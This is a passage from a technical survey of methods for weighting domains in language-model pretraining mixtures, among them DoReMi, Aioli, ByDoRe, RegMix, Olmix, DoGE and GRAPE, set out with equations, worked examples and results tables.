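where $N_d$ is the number of tokens from $d$ in the batch, and $\ell_{\theta,j}$ and $\ell_{\text{ref},j}$ are the losses of the proxy and reference models on token $j$. It then updates the weights,

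$$w_d \leftarrow (1-c)\,\frac{w_d\, e^{\eta_w \lambda_d}}{\sum_i w_i\, e^{\eta_w \lambda_i}} + \frac{c}{m},$$

and takes a gradient step on the proxy model's weighted loss. The fraction is the usual group DRO update, and the constant $c$ mixes in a small amount of equal weighting. Xie and colleagues set $\eta_w = 1$ and $c = 0.001$ without much tuning.

The maximum in the first formula clips negative differences to zero, because the guarantees for group DRO assume non-negative losses. Suppose the proxy model's loss is 0.4 higher than the reference model's on one token and 0.2 lower on another. The average excess is 0.1 before clipping and 0.2 after. Two models of the same size will each do better on some tokens, so a domain can keep a positive $\lambda_d$ after the proxy model matches the reference model's average loss. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the clipped algorithm doesn't strictly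 optimise the worst-case objective.

Smoothing with $c$ prevents a small, lasting difference in excess loss from removing a domain. Suppose one of two domains always had an excess loss 0.01 higher than the other. Without smoothing, the weight of the domain with the lower excess loss would shrink towards zero. With $c = 0.001$, it would level off at about 5%, or at about 0.5% if the difference were 0.1.

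### Why the output is a mixture

Group DRO normally produces a robust model, but DoReMi discards the proxy model and keeps only the domain weights. This makes it possible to train the large model with a standard procedure, without also training a reference model of the same size.

Theory partly supports using the averaged weights. If the losses were convex, the average would approach the hardest mixture, as measured by excess loss. If the weighted loss also had a single minimum, an ordinary model of the same size trained on that mixture would match the robust model.

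Neural networks don't satisfy these conditions, so the match can fail even at equal size. The large model also has different trade-offs between domains. It may have enough capacity to fit two domains that compete for parameters in the proxy model, or it may keep improving on a domain where the proxy model has stalled. The third step doesn't use the large model's losses to adjust the domain weights, so the worst-case protection applies at most to the proxy model.

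Averaging also discards the order in which the weights changed. If a domain had a weight of 0.90 for the first tenth of the search and 0.01 afterwards, its average would be about 0.10. A tenth of the large model's data would then come from that domain throughout training, although the domain was useful to the proxy model mainly at the start.

Discarding the robust models did little harm in practice. The table compares models of equal size on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains. It gives the average loss per token, or log-perplexity, with all domains weighted equally, followed by the worst-domain loss.

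| Model size | Default mixture | Proxy model | Ordinary model trained on the proxy's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million parameters | 2.32 / 2.39 | 2.27 / 2.33 | 2.13 / 2.19 |
| 1 billion parameters | 1.87 / 1.94 | 2.02 / 2.11 | 1.83 / 1.92 |

The ordinary models beat the robust ones even on worst-domain loss, the measure closest to what group DRO is designed to minimize. At 1 billion parameters, the proxy model was worse than the default model on all 22 domains. Xie and colleagues suspect this is because the weights scale the losses in the proxy model's training but change the sampling in the final model's. This is consistent with An and colleagues and Li and colleagues, who both found noisier gradients with scaled losses.

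### Results on the Pile

In the main 2023 experiment, a proxy model with 280 million parameters was used to set the domain weights for a model with 8 billion. The large model trained with these weights averaged 26.6% accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks, compared with 20.0% for the same size of model trained on the default mixture. Each prompt included one worked example. The reweighted model reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, about 2.6 times faster. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

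The full run covered about 105 billion tokens, which was short even then. Xie noted in a blog post, also called *DoReMi*, that open models were already training on more than a trillion.

The table shows the weights and losses for eight of the domains. Both loss columns are for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the last one shows its losses when trained with the weights from the 280-million-parameter proxy.

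| Domain | Default weight | Weight, 280M proxy | Weight, 1B proxy | Loss, default | Loss, DoReMi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 12.0% | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5% | 10.2% | 32.9% | 1.66 | 1.36 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| PubMed abstracts | 8.5% | 1.1% | 14.6% | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| PubMed Central (full papers) | 10.7% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.60 | 1.46 |
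| ArXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 1.64 | 1.38 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% | 1.6% | 1.67 | 1.42 |
| PhilPapers (philosophy) | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.67 | 1.39 |

The loss fell on all 22 domains, including the 13 whose weights DoReMi reduced. The average loss fell from 1.64 to 1.40 (a drop in perplexity from about 5.2 to 4.1), and the worst-domain loss fell from 1.71 to 1.46.

However, the size of the gain depended heavily on the proxy model. Average accuracy was 21.1% with weights from a 70-million-parameter proxy, 22.5% with 150 million, 26.6% with 280 million and 22.4% with 1 billion. All four beat the default mixture's 20.0%, but the 6.5-point gain came from the best of the four searches, and the other three gained 1 to 2.5 points. When the final model was the same size as its proxy, the average loss fell by 0.19 at 280 million parameters but by only 0.02 to 0.04 at the three larger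 sizes, where three to seven domains failed to improve. The 280-million-parameter search may simply have produced an unusually good mixture.

Xie and colleagues also tested the two parts of the excess loss separately, with 280-million-parameter models. One version gave more weight to domains where the proxy model's raw loss was high, and the other gave more weight to domains where the reference model's loss was low.

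| Criterion for the weights | Average loss | Worst-domain loss | Domains better than with the default mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default mixture | 2.32 | 2.39 | – |
| Excess loss (DoReMi) | 2.13 | 2.19 | 22 |
| High raw loss | 2.62 | 2.66 | 0 |
| Low reference loss | 4.18 | 4.27 | 0 |

Weighting by raw loss made the worst domain worse, as it did for Oren and colleagues. But with the default mixture, the 8-billion-parameter model's losses on the 22 domains all lay between 1.58 and 1.71, a narrow range that is hard to explain for text as different as emails, patents and source code. If the domains were about equally hard, raw and excess loss should have led to similar weights.

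### How every domain could improve

A model with a lower loss on every domain also has a lower weighted average loss under any weights, including the default ones. DoReMi's improvement on every domain therefore means that the model trained on the default mixture had not reached the lowest loss achievable on that mixture. This is consistent with weights trading one domain against another, because DoReMi's mixture moved the model closer to the frontier between domains rather than along it. It did so within 200,000 steps, so the benefit could shrink in a longer run.

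DoReMi's mixture sped up learning on ArXiv even though it cut ArXiv's share from about 11 billion tokens to 0.4 billion. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text takes few examples to learn, and that very unpredictable text also needs few because it resembles what a model outputs before training. If so, a mixture can include less of both and more text of medium difficulty, and what the model learns from that text may carry over to the other domains.

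They illustrate the first half of this idea with three artificial domains and a vocabulary of three tokens. The first domain always produces the same token. The second produces the tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third produces all three equally often. A separate model for each domain starts by assuming equal probabilities, with as much confidence as if it had already seen one token. After $n$ tokens, its expected squared error is

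$$\frac{nH + \Delta}{(n+1)^2},$$

where $H$ measures how unpredictable the domain is and $\Delta$ is the squared error of the starting assumption. With 500 tokens to share out, DoReMi gave the domains weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0. The formula then gives these errors:

| Domain | $H$ | $\Delta$ | Error, equal weights | Error, DoReMi's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same token | 0 | 0.67 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
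| Probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.0027 | 0.0015 |
| All tokens equally likely | 0.67 | 0 | 0.0040 | 0 |

The error on the first domain also falls by about a quarter, although the rounded figures don't show it. The third domain needs no data because the model's starting assumption is exactly right, and a finite sample can only make the model less accurate there.

This depends on the perfect starting point. If the third domain's probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the domain would still be very unpredictable, but the error on it with no data would be 0.047, nearly 13 times the error with equal sampling. No domain in the Pile consists of random tokens, so this mechanism can't by itself explain the gains there. The example also leaves out transfer, because each domain has its own parameters. Transfer from web text more plausibly explains the improvement on ArXiv, but the experiments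 on the Pile can't isolate it because they changed all the weights at once.

### GLaM and iterated DoReMi

The second test used the GLaM dataset, which has 8 domains. Its developers had tuned the domain weights on downstream tasks, but Xie and colleagues started from equal weights. After one round of DoReMi, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the resulting weights was about as accurate as one trained with equal weights.

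They then repeated the search, using the weights from each round to train the reference model for the next. They stopped when no weight changed by more than 0.001, which took three rounds.

| Kind of text | Round 1 | Rounds 2 and 3 | Tuned on downstream tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 44% | 51% | 42% |
| Conversations | 10% | 22% | 27% |
| Books | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| Forums | 16% | 4% | 2% |
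| News | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Wikipedia | 9% | 5% | 6% |

The second-round weights gave accuracy comparable to that of the tuned weights, even though the tuning had used tasks from the evaluation. This is good evidence that DoReMi can find a sensible mixture without knowing the tasks. But there is also reason for caution about relying on a single round, because a new reference model cut the weight of forums to a quarter of its previous value and doubled that of conversations. Compared with the first-round weights, the second-round weights did slightly worse for a final model with 280 million parameters but better for the one with 8 billion.

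### Aioli's comparison with equal sampling

The Pile results compare DoReMi with a mixture that the dataset's makers chose by judgement. Equal sampling is a simpler alternative that needs no search. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared equal sampling with five ways of choosing a mixture on SlimPajama, a collection of text from seven domains. They trained models with 160 million parameters on the whole collection and on five combinations of two or three domains.

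The table gives the test perplexity with equal sampling, averaged over the domains with equal weight, and how much each method changes that average. Negative numbers are improvements. DoReMi's reference and proxy models each trained for as long as the final model in the full search, and for a quarter as long in the short search.

| Domains | Equal sampling | DoReMi, full search | DoReMi, short search | Aioli |
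|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.53 | −0.31 | −0.01 | −0.21 |
| GitHub, C4 | 35.99 | +5.30 | +1.82 | −0.34 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.19 | −0.22 | −0.70 | −0.44 |
| ArXiv, Books, StackExchange | 35.11 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.58 | +6.90 | +1.16 | −0.20 |
| All seven | 26.43 | +0.70 | +2.34 | −0.24 |

DoReMi's full search beat equal sampling in three of the six cases and lost in the other three, twice by a wide margin. No earlier method beat equal sampling in all six. Skill-It, which measures in advance how training on each domain affects the others, came closest, with five wins.

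DoReMi lost in every combination that includes GitHub. In the two where it lost by the most, the longer search gave a worse mixture than the shorter one, which suggests that the weights were moving in the wrong direction.

The comparison measures average perplexity, but DoReMi minimises the worst excess loss, so it doesn't test exactly what DoReMi is for. The final runs also used only 82 to 655 million tokens, at most a 160th as many as the original run on the Pile. Chen and colleagues set the step size for the weights to 0.01, while Xie and colleagues used 1. The result shows that DoReMi is not a safe replacement for equal sampling in small models, but it leaves open how the two compare at the scale of the original experiment.

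### A matrix of effects between domains

Chen and colleagues explain these results with a framework that covers several methods at once. They suppose that over a short period of training, the loss on each domain changes linearly with the mixture:

$$L_i^{t+1} = L_i^t - \sum_j A_{ij}\, w_j .$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ measures how much training on domain $j$ lowers the loss on domain $i$, so the sum of column $j$ is the total benefit of training on $j$. To reduce the total loss, an exponential update should multiply the weight of $j$ by $\exp(\eta_w \sum_i A_{ij})$.

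DoReMi's update has the same form if $A$ is diagonal and $A_{jj}$ is domain $j$'s excess loss, clipped at zero. The update therefore does not account for how training on one domain affects the others. DoGE does, by setting the off-diagonal entries to inner products of gradients.

To see whether the missing entries matter, Chen and colleagues paused training, tried a range of mixtures for the next 100 steps, and fitted the matrix to the resulting losses. For GitHub and C4, a collection of web text, the best full matrix and the best diagonal one at one such point were

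$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.119 & 0.027 \\ -0.010 & 0.104 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{diag}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.135 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.098 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the full matrix, GitHub's column adds up to 0.109 and C4's to 0.131, so C4 should gain weight. Training on C4 improves performance on GitHub, while training on GitHub slightly harms performance on C4. The diagonal matrix leaves out both effects and favours GitHub, 0.135 to 0.098. They found the same kind of reversal for ArXiv and StackExchange, where DoReMi still beat equal sampling, so moving the weights in the wrong direction at one point doesn't determine the outcome of a run.

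Across methods and the smaller combinations of domains, the similarity between a method's matrix and the fitted matrix explained about half of the variation in the method's improvement over equal sampling ($R^2 = 0.49$). The missing entries are therefore a plausible but incomplete explanation for DoReMi's failures.

The diagonal matrix is also an interpretation, because it describes what would have to be true for DoReMi's update to minimise average loss. DoReMi responds to transfer indirectly. If training on web text lowers the excess loss on Wikipedia, Wikipedia's weight grows more slowly, but web text gets no extra weight for this reduction. Common gradient descent and Lookahead DRO address this limitation in classifiers.

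The paper's method, Aioli, estimates the whole matrix during the final run. It divides training into 20 rounds. At the start of each, it trains briefly on several mixtures, each giving extra weight to a different domain, and records how every domain's validation loss changes. It then solves for the matrix, updates the domain weights and trains on the new mixture for the rest of the round. This needs no extra training runs, although the repeated validation takes some computation.

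Aioli beat equal sampling in all six cases, by 0.27 points of perplexity on average. The gains were small, about 1% of the perplexity in most cases, and Chen and colleagues tuned Aioli's settings for each combination of domains while using one configuration for DoReMi. Aioli was more useful for correcting the mixtures that DoReMi had found in its short searches. When they started from those mixtures and let Aioli adjust them during the final run, perplexity fell in all six cases, by 0.2 to 2.2 points.

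Changing the mixture during training may itself matter, because a single averaged mixture can't adjust when the domains' relative column totals change. With GitHub and C4 in equal shares, GitHub had the larger column total after 2,000 steps (0.135 against 0.098), but C4 was slightly ahead after 4,000 steps (0.017 against 0.016).

### Oscillating weights and ByDoRe

When a model sees most text only once, each batch gives a new, noisy estimate of the excess losses. A DoReMi batch on the Pile has 512 sequences, or about 23 from each domain. If the estimate for one domain is typically wrong by 0.05, then with a step size of 1, each error changes that domain's weight by about 5%. Over 1,000 steps, independent errors would typically add up to about 1.6 in the exponent, which could change the weight nearly fivefold if nothing counteracted them.

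*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) plots DoReMi's weights during such one-pass training and shows large, persistent swings. Xie and colleagues had reported that the weights became fairly stable after 50,000 steps, but they plotted a moving average over roughly the last 100 steps, which would hide much of the batch-to-batch movement. DoReMi uses only the average over the whole run, so oscillation doesn't necessarily spoil the mixture, but the search has to run longer before that average is reliable.

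Their method, ByDoRe, replaces the single vector of weights with a probability distribution over possible vectors. At each step it does the following:

1. Measure the proxy model's loss on a small batch from each domain.
2. Feed these losses to a small network, which outputs the parameters of one Gamma distribution (a distribution over positive numbers) per domain.
3. Draw a number from each Gamma distribution, and use these numbers as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which produces weights that sum to one.
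4. Draw the weights, sample a training batch in those proportions, and update the proxy model.
5. Adjust the small network so that its weights lower the loss on a validation set, with a KL penalty that keeps the distribution close to uniform over all possible mixtures.

The final mixture is the expected value of the weights. One noisy batch now has less effect, because it changes the mixture only through a network trained on all the earlier batches, and because the penalty discourages extreme weights. When Yuan and colleagues removed the probability distributions and optimised the weights directly, the weights oscillated and ended up almost entirely on Pile-CC, the source of the validation set.

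The fifth step also changes the objective. ByDoRe minimises the loss on a chosen validation set and has no worst-case term, so it is not a form of group DRO and does not specifically protect domains outside that set.

Yuan and colleagues searched for domain weights with a 1-million-parameter proxy model and then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each. They used 17 domains of the Pile in one test and only GitHub and a collection of company emails in the other. The table gives average accuracy over 13 tasks. RegMix uses regression on many small training runs to predict the loss of a mixture.

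| Mixture | Accuracy, 17 domains | Accuracy, code and emails only |
|---|---|---|
| Weights chosen by people | 45.75% | 37.72% |
| Pile-CC only | 47.83% | – |
| DoReMi | 47.94% | 38.18% |
| RegMix | 48.22% | 33.15% |
| ByDoRe | 48.50% | 38.35% |

ByDoRe leads DoReMi by 0.6 points in the first test and 0.2 in the second. Without repeated runs, differences of that size are weak evidence that ByDoRe's mixture is better. In the 17-domain results, training on web pages alone gave almost the same accuracy as DoReMi's mixture, so most of DoReMi's advantage over the hand-chosen weights on these tasks may come from using more web text.

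The reduction in computation is much clearer. On 17 domains, ByDoRe's search took $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations and DoReMi's took $2.1 \times 10^{18}$, about 87 times as many. But training the final model takes about $9 \times 10^{20}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, so with such a small proxy model even DoReMi's search added only about 0.2% to the total. The reduction would matter more with proxy models as large as those in the original paper.

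Yuan and colleagues also found that, during the search, sampling each batch in proportion to the domain weights gave a lower validation loss than sampling domains equally and scaling their losses by the weights. They tested this only in ByDoRe, but the result supports Xie and colleagues' suggestion that a sampling-based version of group DRO might improve DoReMi.

### Reference models, domains and scale

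DoReMi's reference model trains on the starting mixture, so a domain with a small share of that mixture may have too high a reference loss and get too little weight. On GLaM, the weights changed a lot between rounds, which shows that the choice of reference model can matter. Iterating lets the weights settle, but a stable mixture isn't necessarily the best one.

How the data is divided into domains also matters. In these experiments, each domain was a source, and all sources began with equal weight regardless of size. If Pile-CC were split at random into two domains, the worst-case objective would stay the same, because both halves have the same excess loss. But together they would start with twice the weight of any other domain, and since DoReMi averages the weights over the whole search, some of that extra weight would remain in the final mixture. Xie and colleagues expect finer domains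 to increase the gains, but warn that with very fine ones, group DRO could put all its weight on a few bad examples.

The weights also depend on how long the search runs. In *Chameleon* (2025), DoReMi gave ArXiv a weight of 0.251 after 1,000 steps, 0.172 after 2,000, 0.095 after 5,000 and 0.057 after 10,000. A developer who stopped at 1,000 steps would therefore give ArXiv more than four times the share of data it would get at 10,000. If these are running averages from a single search, the average weight over the last 5,000 steps was only about 0.02, and most of the final figure comes from the first few thousand steps.

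The size of the proxy model can change the result just as much. On the Pile, the 280-million-parameter proxy gave Pile-CC five times the weight that the 1-billion-parameter proxy did. Xie and colleagues describe the limits of transfer between scales as an open question. Later tests provide little evidence about these limits, because Chen and colleagues used small final models, and the larger experiments in *DataFlex* (2026) used final models only three times as big as their proxies, which had 0.5 and 1 billion parameters.

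A lower loss in a small model also doesn't always mean a better mixture. Among the models that Chen and colleagues trained on all seven SlimPajama domains, those with lower perplexity tended to do worse on downstream tasks.

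## Pretraining mixtures for average loss and for many target tasks

The main alternative to DoReMi drops the worst-case objective. A developer trains many small models with standard training, each on a different fixed mixture, and fits a function that predicts the loss from training on any other mixture. The developer then trains the large model on the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss.

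### Fitting a function from mixture to loss

RegMix is a 2025 method on which several later ones build. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) describes its main experiment, which trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each on random mixtures of 17 domains from the Pile. RegMix fits an ensemble of decision trees to the results, uses it to predict the loss for each mixture in a large pool of new random ones, and averages the mixtures with the lowest predicted loss. The target in this experiment was the loss on web pages.

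Data mixing laws replace the decision trees with a formula. In the version that Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) use in *Olmix*, the predicted loss on task $i$ for a mixture $w$ is

$$\hat f_i(w) = c_i + \exp\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, w_j\Big),$$

where $c_i$ is a part that no mixture changes, and a lower $a_{ij}$ means that domain $j$ helps more with task $i$. Under this formula, moving weight from one domain to another always changes the loss on a task in the same direction, whatever else is in the mixture. The best mixture for a single task therefore consists of one domain, unless something limits its weight. Several domains share the weight only because different tasks favour different domains.

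Treating each domain's effect separately is probably too simple. When Mao and Du reanalysed the RegMix runs, they added a term for every pair of domains, which makes 153 terms for 17 domains. Several domains that looked weak on their own lowered the loss when combined with others, especially web text.

### Design choices in Olmix

Chen, Murray and colleagues developed Olmix for Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They tested each design choice by training models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, divided into 24 topics. They scored each model by its average bits per byte over 52 benchmarks, which is the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length, so lower scores are better.

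| Choice | Finding |
|---|---|
| Size of the small models | Rank correlation with the large models was 0.73 at 1 million parameters and about 0.9 from 15 million upwards |
| Number of small models | About $3(m+1)$ are enough for $m$ domains, or 75 for 24 topics |
| Type of function | The formula above fitted best with 75 or more runs; decision trees needed more than 118 for a good fit |
| What to predict | A separate function for each task gave 0.765 bits per byte, and one function for the average gave 0.774 |
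| Where to sample mixtures | Sampling around natural proportions gave 0.765, and sampling around a poor starting mixture gave 0.797 |

The formula has $m+1$ unknowns per task, so a unique solution needs at least $m+1$ runs, and the additional runs help average out noise. The number of runs also helps explain why earlier papers disagreed about the best function, since a different formula fitted best with only 25 runs.

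### Limits on repeated data

A large weight on a small domain means many passes through its text, as in the Swahili example. Allowing at most $k$ passes through the $n_d$ tokens of domain $d$, in a run of $T$ tokens, means requiring

$$w_d \le \frac{k\,n_d}{T}.$$

With at most $k = 4$ passes over each domain, a domain of 10 billion tokens can make up at most 4% of the mixture in a run of 1 trillion tokens. Chen and colleagues chose four passes because earlier work had found that up to four do almost no harm. Results from the small models cannot show that this limit is needed, because each trains on 3 billion tokens and would never repeat a document even if it trained only on that domain.

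The best result, 0.765 bits per byte, came from letting the small models use any mixture and applying the repetition limit only to the final mixture. When the limit applied only to the small models' mixtures, the final mixture still repeated one domain five times. Applying it to both gave 0.786, probably because the small models then covered too few mixtures.

The limit on repeats changes the mixture considerably. Relaxing it from two passes to no limit steadily raised the weight on software development and lowered the weight on literature, so literature had mostly been a substitute for scarcer and more useful text. UniMax, an older rule described in the survey by Chen and colleagues, samples domains as equally as a limit on repeats allows and needs no small models.

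### Reusing a mixture when the domains change

Developers add, remove and revise datasets throughout a project, and each change makes the last mixture out of date. Olmix avoids repeating the full search by freezing the relative shares of the unchanged domains and treating them as a single domain. Suppose three domains have shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and developers add a fourth. The new search only has to find the share of the old group and the share of the new domain. If these are 0.4 and 0.6, the full mixture is 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6.

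Reuse reduces performance only slightly if the best relative shares of the old domains hardly change, but the loss is larger if old and new domains affect the same tasks. For example, new code datasets and the web topic on software development both help with coding benchmarks, so partial reuse recalculates that topic's share as well.

The main test started with the 24 web topics and ended with 64 domains after five changes, which included adding 15 programming languages and splitting a collection of scientific PDFs into topics.

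| Method | Small models trained | Improvement in bits per byte over natural proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Full search after each change, $3(m+1)$ runs | 832 | 12.2% |
| Full search after each change, about $m+1$ runs | about 270 | 10.8% |
| New search that also uses old runs | 268 | 11.4% |
| Mixture reuse | 216 | 11.6% |
| Partial reuse | 272 | 12.0% |

Mixture reuse thus needed 74% less computation than the largest search, counting only the small models. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest search took about three quarters as much computation as training one of the 1-billion-parameter models. That is about 0.2% of the computation needed to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, so the saving matters mainly to developers who test many changes at small scale.

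The 11.6% improvement is over natural proportions, the weights that ERM uses. Equal sampling might have been a harder baseline, since no earlier method in Aioli's comparison beat it consistently. Still, the gain is large. The best mixture from partial reuse matched the final result of natural proportions in about 20,000 steps instead of 61,000.

### What an average leaves behind

An average over benchmarks depends on how many of each kind it includes. Suppose that code makes up a share $p$ of the mixture and web text makes up the rest, and that the loss is $e^{-2p}$ on every coding benchmark and $e^{-(1-p)}$ on a common-sense benchmark.

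| Objective | Share of code | Coding loss | Common-sense loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of one coding and one common-sense benchmark | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Average of four coding benchmarks and one common-sense benchmark | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| The same, with common-sense loss at most 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Worst benchmark | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Adding three more coding benchmarks removes all web text from the mixture. A developer can prevent this by giving equal weight to each capability instead of each benchmark, which produces the result in the first row again. A constraint is more direct because it sets the highest loss the developer will accept. Both methods need a separate prediction for each capability, which a single function fitted to the average cannot provide.

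The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Poolside, a company that builds coding models, chose its pretraining mixtures. Poolside designed the mixture for M.1 by hand and found that it repeated the most valuable data too often. For XS.2, it trained about 60 models with roughly 0.5 billion parameters, each on about 60 billion tokens. It then fitted separate functions to predict scores for five capabilities: coding, mathematical reasoning, science and engineering knowledge, common sense, and general knowledge. The chosen mixture maximises a weighted sum of the predicted scores, with a KL penalty and a limit on how far it can move from a hand-designed mixture. Staying close to a known mixture was a sensible precaution, because the data came in more than 50 groups and the Olmix rule would call for over 150 runs for that many.

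Poolside compared the two mixtures in a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The optimised mixture raised scores by 43% on the coding benchmark HumanEval+, 41% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The score also rose by 39% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark not used in the optimisation. But scores fell by 6.8% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and by about 1% on three tests of common sense. All of these are relative changes. Poolside attributes the declines to the objectives it chose. For a coding model, the gains may justify the declines, which the separate functions let the developer estimate before training.

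### DoGE and GRAPE

Domain reweighting with generalisation estimation (DoGE) needs one small model instead of dozens. During training, it compares each source domain's gradient with the average gradient of the targets and gives more weight to the domains whose gradients align best with that average. It therefore improves average performance across the targets, but a target that few domains help can fall behind the others.

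*GRAPE* addresses this by applying group DRO to the targets. It has domain weights $w_k$ for the sources of training text and task weights $z_n$ for the target tasks. It measures progress on task $n$ by the rate of improvement,

$$r_n = \frac{l_n(\theta_t) - l_n(\theta_{t+1})}{l_n(\theta_t)},$$

which is the fraction of the task's loss that one training step removes. A task whose loss falls from 4.0 to 3.9 has a rate of 2.5%, and one whose loss falls from 1.0 to 0.95 has a rate of 5%, although the first fell by more in absolute terms.

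The objective is to maximise the lowest rate of improvement. To first order, $r_n$ is the step size times the inner product of $\nabla \log l_n$ with the training gradient $\sum_k w_k g_k$. This gives two exponential updates:

$$z_n \leftarrow \frac{z_n}{Z_z} \exp\Big(-\eta_z \big\langle \nabla \log l_n,\, \textstyle\sum_k w_k g_k \big\rangle\Big), \qquad
w_k \leftarrow \frac{w_k}{Z_w} \exp\Big(\eta_w \big\langle g_k,\, \textstyle\sum_n z_n \nabla \log l_n \big\rangle\Big),$$

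where $Z_z$ and $Z_w$ make each set of weights sum to one. The first update moves task weight to the tasks that improve most slowly. The second moves training towards the domains that help those tasks.

For example, suppose a step on domain A improves task 1 by 4% and task 2 not at all, while a step on domain B improves task 1 by 1% and task 2 by 2%. If both tasks count equally, A has the larger total, so repeated updates move all the domain weight to A and task 2 stops improving. GRAPE gives task 2 more weight because it improves more slowly. Once task 2 has more than 60% of the task weight, domain B scores higher than A. The two tasks improve equally fast, by 1.6% per step, when 20% of the training data comes from A and 80% from B.

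GRAPE needs no reference model because it divides each task's improvement by its current loss. But a task that has reached its lowest achievable loss stops improving, so it keeps gaining weight, as a noisy domain does in ordinary group DRO. The convergence proof does not resolve this because it assumes that the weight goes to the task with the highest loss, which may not be the one improving most slowly.

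GRAPE runs while the final model trains. With seven domains and six tasks, updating the domain and task weights every 100 steps adds about 15% to the gradient computations.

### GRAPE's results on reasoning and on new languages

The main experiment used a corpus with 20 topic clusters and six multiple-choice benchmarks as targets. Models with 125 million parameters were trained on 1.6 billion tokens, and models with 700 million parameters on 7.8 billion. CRISP, one of the baselines, matches examples from the target tasks to the training clusters and weights the clusters accordingly. The last column shows the benchmark on which each method did worst relative to equal sampling.

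| Model | Method | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy on any task | Worst change from equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | Equal sampling | 40.9 | 23.1 | – |
| | RegMix | 41.0 | 24.7 | −1.9 |
| | CRISP | 42.0 | 22.7 | −1.6 |
| | DoGE | 42.5 | 24.6 | −2.6 |
| | GRAPE | 44.2 | 26.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.7B | Equal sampling | 48.1 | 28.1 | – |
| | DoGE | 48.7 | 26.0 | −2.6 |
| | GRAPE | 49.6 | 28.6 | 0.0 |

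GRAPE had the best average at both sizes, and its score on the logic benchmark LogiQA did not drop as DoGE's did. The results for the weakest tasks are less informative than the average because these tasks offer four answers per question, so guessing would score about 25%.

The choice of progress measure seems to matter little. On 12 other combinations of tasks, GRAPE always had a lower average loss than equal sampling and DoGE, and so did a version that used the absolute fall in loss. Of the three measures compared, the rate of improvement gave the best result in only seven of the 12 combinations.

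In the multilingual experiment, the training text was in English, French, German, Spanish, Russian and Italian, and the eight target languages were Turkish, Danish, Catalan, Polish, Romanian, Portuguese, Dutch and Ukrainian. GRAPE had a lower loss than equal sampling and DoGE on all eight targets. RegMix helped slightly with four of them but did worse than equal sampling on Dutch and Danish. CRISP helped only with Turkish.

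GRAPE's weights followed the relations between languages to some extent. Russian gained weight while Ukrainian and Polish were priorities. Turkish has no close relative among the sources, and it kept a high task weight while German and French gained domain weight. A developer who wanted a Polish model would add Polish text, so the experiment is mainly useful for testing whether GRAPE can find helpful sources for a target missing from the training data.

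### Scaling a domain's loss instead of its share

All these methods change how often the model sees each domain. *Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) instead proposes keeping the sampling fixed and multiplying each domain's loss by a factor.

Scaling gives the same average update as changed sampling, but the noise differs. If a domain supplies a share $m$ of each batch of $B$ examples and should count for $m'$, and one example's gradient has noise variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in the domain's contribution is

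$$\frac{m'\sigma^2}{B} \;\text{ with changed sampling}, \qquad \frac{m'}{m}\cdot\frac{m'\sigma^2}{B} \;\text{ with scaled losses}.$$

Doubling a domain's weight by scaling its loss produces twice as much noise in its contribution as doubling it by sampling the domain more often. But scaling takes no tokens from other domains and doesn't use up the domain's data any faster. In plain stochastic gradient descent, scaling amounts to giving each domain its own learning rate.

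Li and colleagues prove an advantage of scaling each domain's learning rate separately in a linear model with two domains that depend on separate parameters. Each domain's final loss then depends only on its own number of examples and learning rate, and more examples always lower the best achievable loss. Any other mixture gives one domain fewer examples, so that domain must end with a higher loss than it had with the original mixture and its own best rate. Therefore, no change of mixture with a shared rate can match scaling on both domains. However, real domains share most of their parameters, and the result does not show that scaling beats every other mixture on both domains.

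They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of general web text and mathematics. The table shows accuracy with one of the three optimisers they tried.

| Web text : mathematics | Loss factor for mathematics, relative to web text | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 : 1 | 1 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| 7 : 1 | 2 | 32.3 | 38.6 |
| 7 : 1 | 4 | 32.1 | 43.3 |
| 7 : 1 | 7 | 31.2 | 49.0 |
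| 3 : 1 | 1 | 32.2 | 43.7 |
| 3 : 1 | 2 | 32.2 | 51.4 |
| 1 : 1 | 1 | 31.7 | 59.9 |

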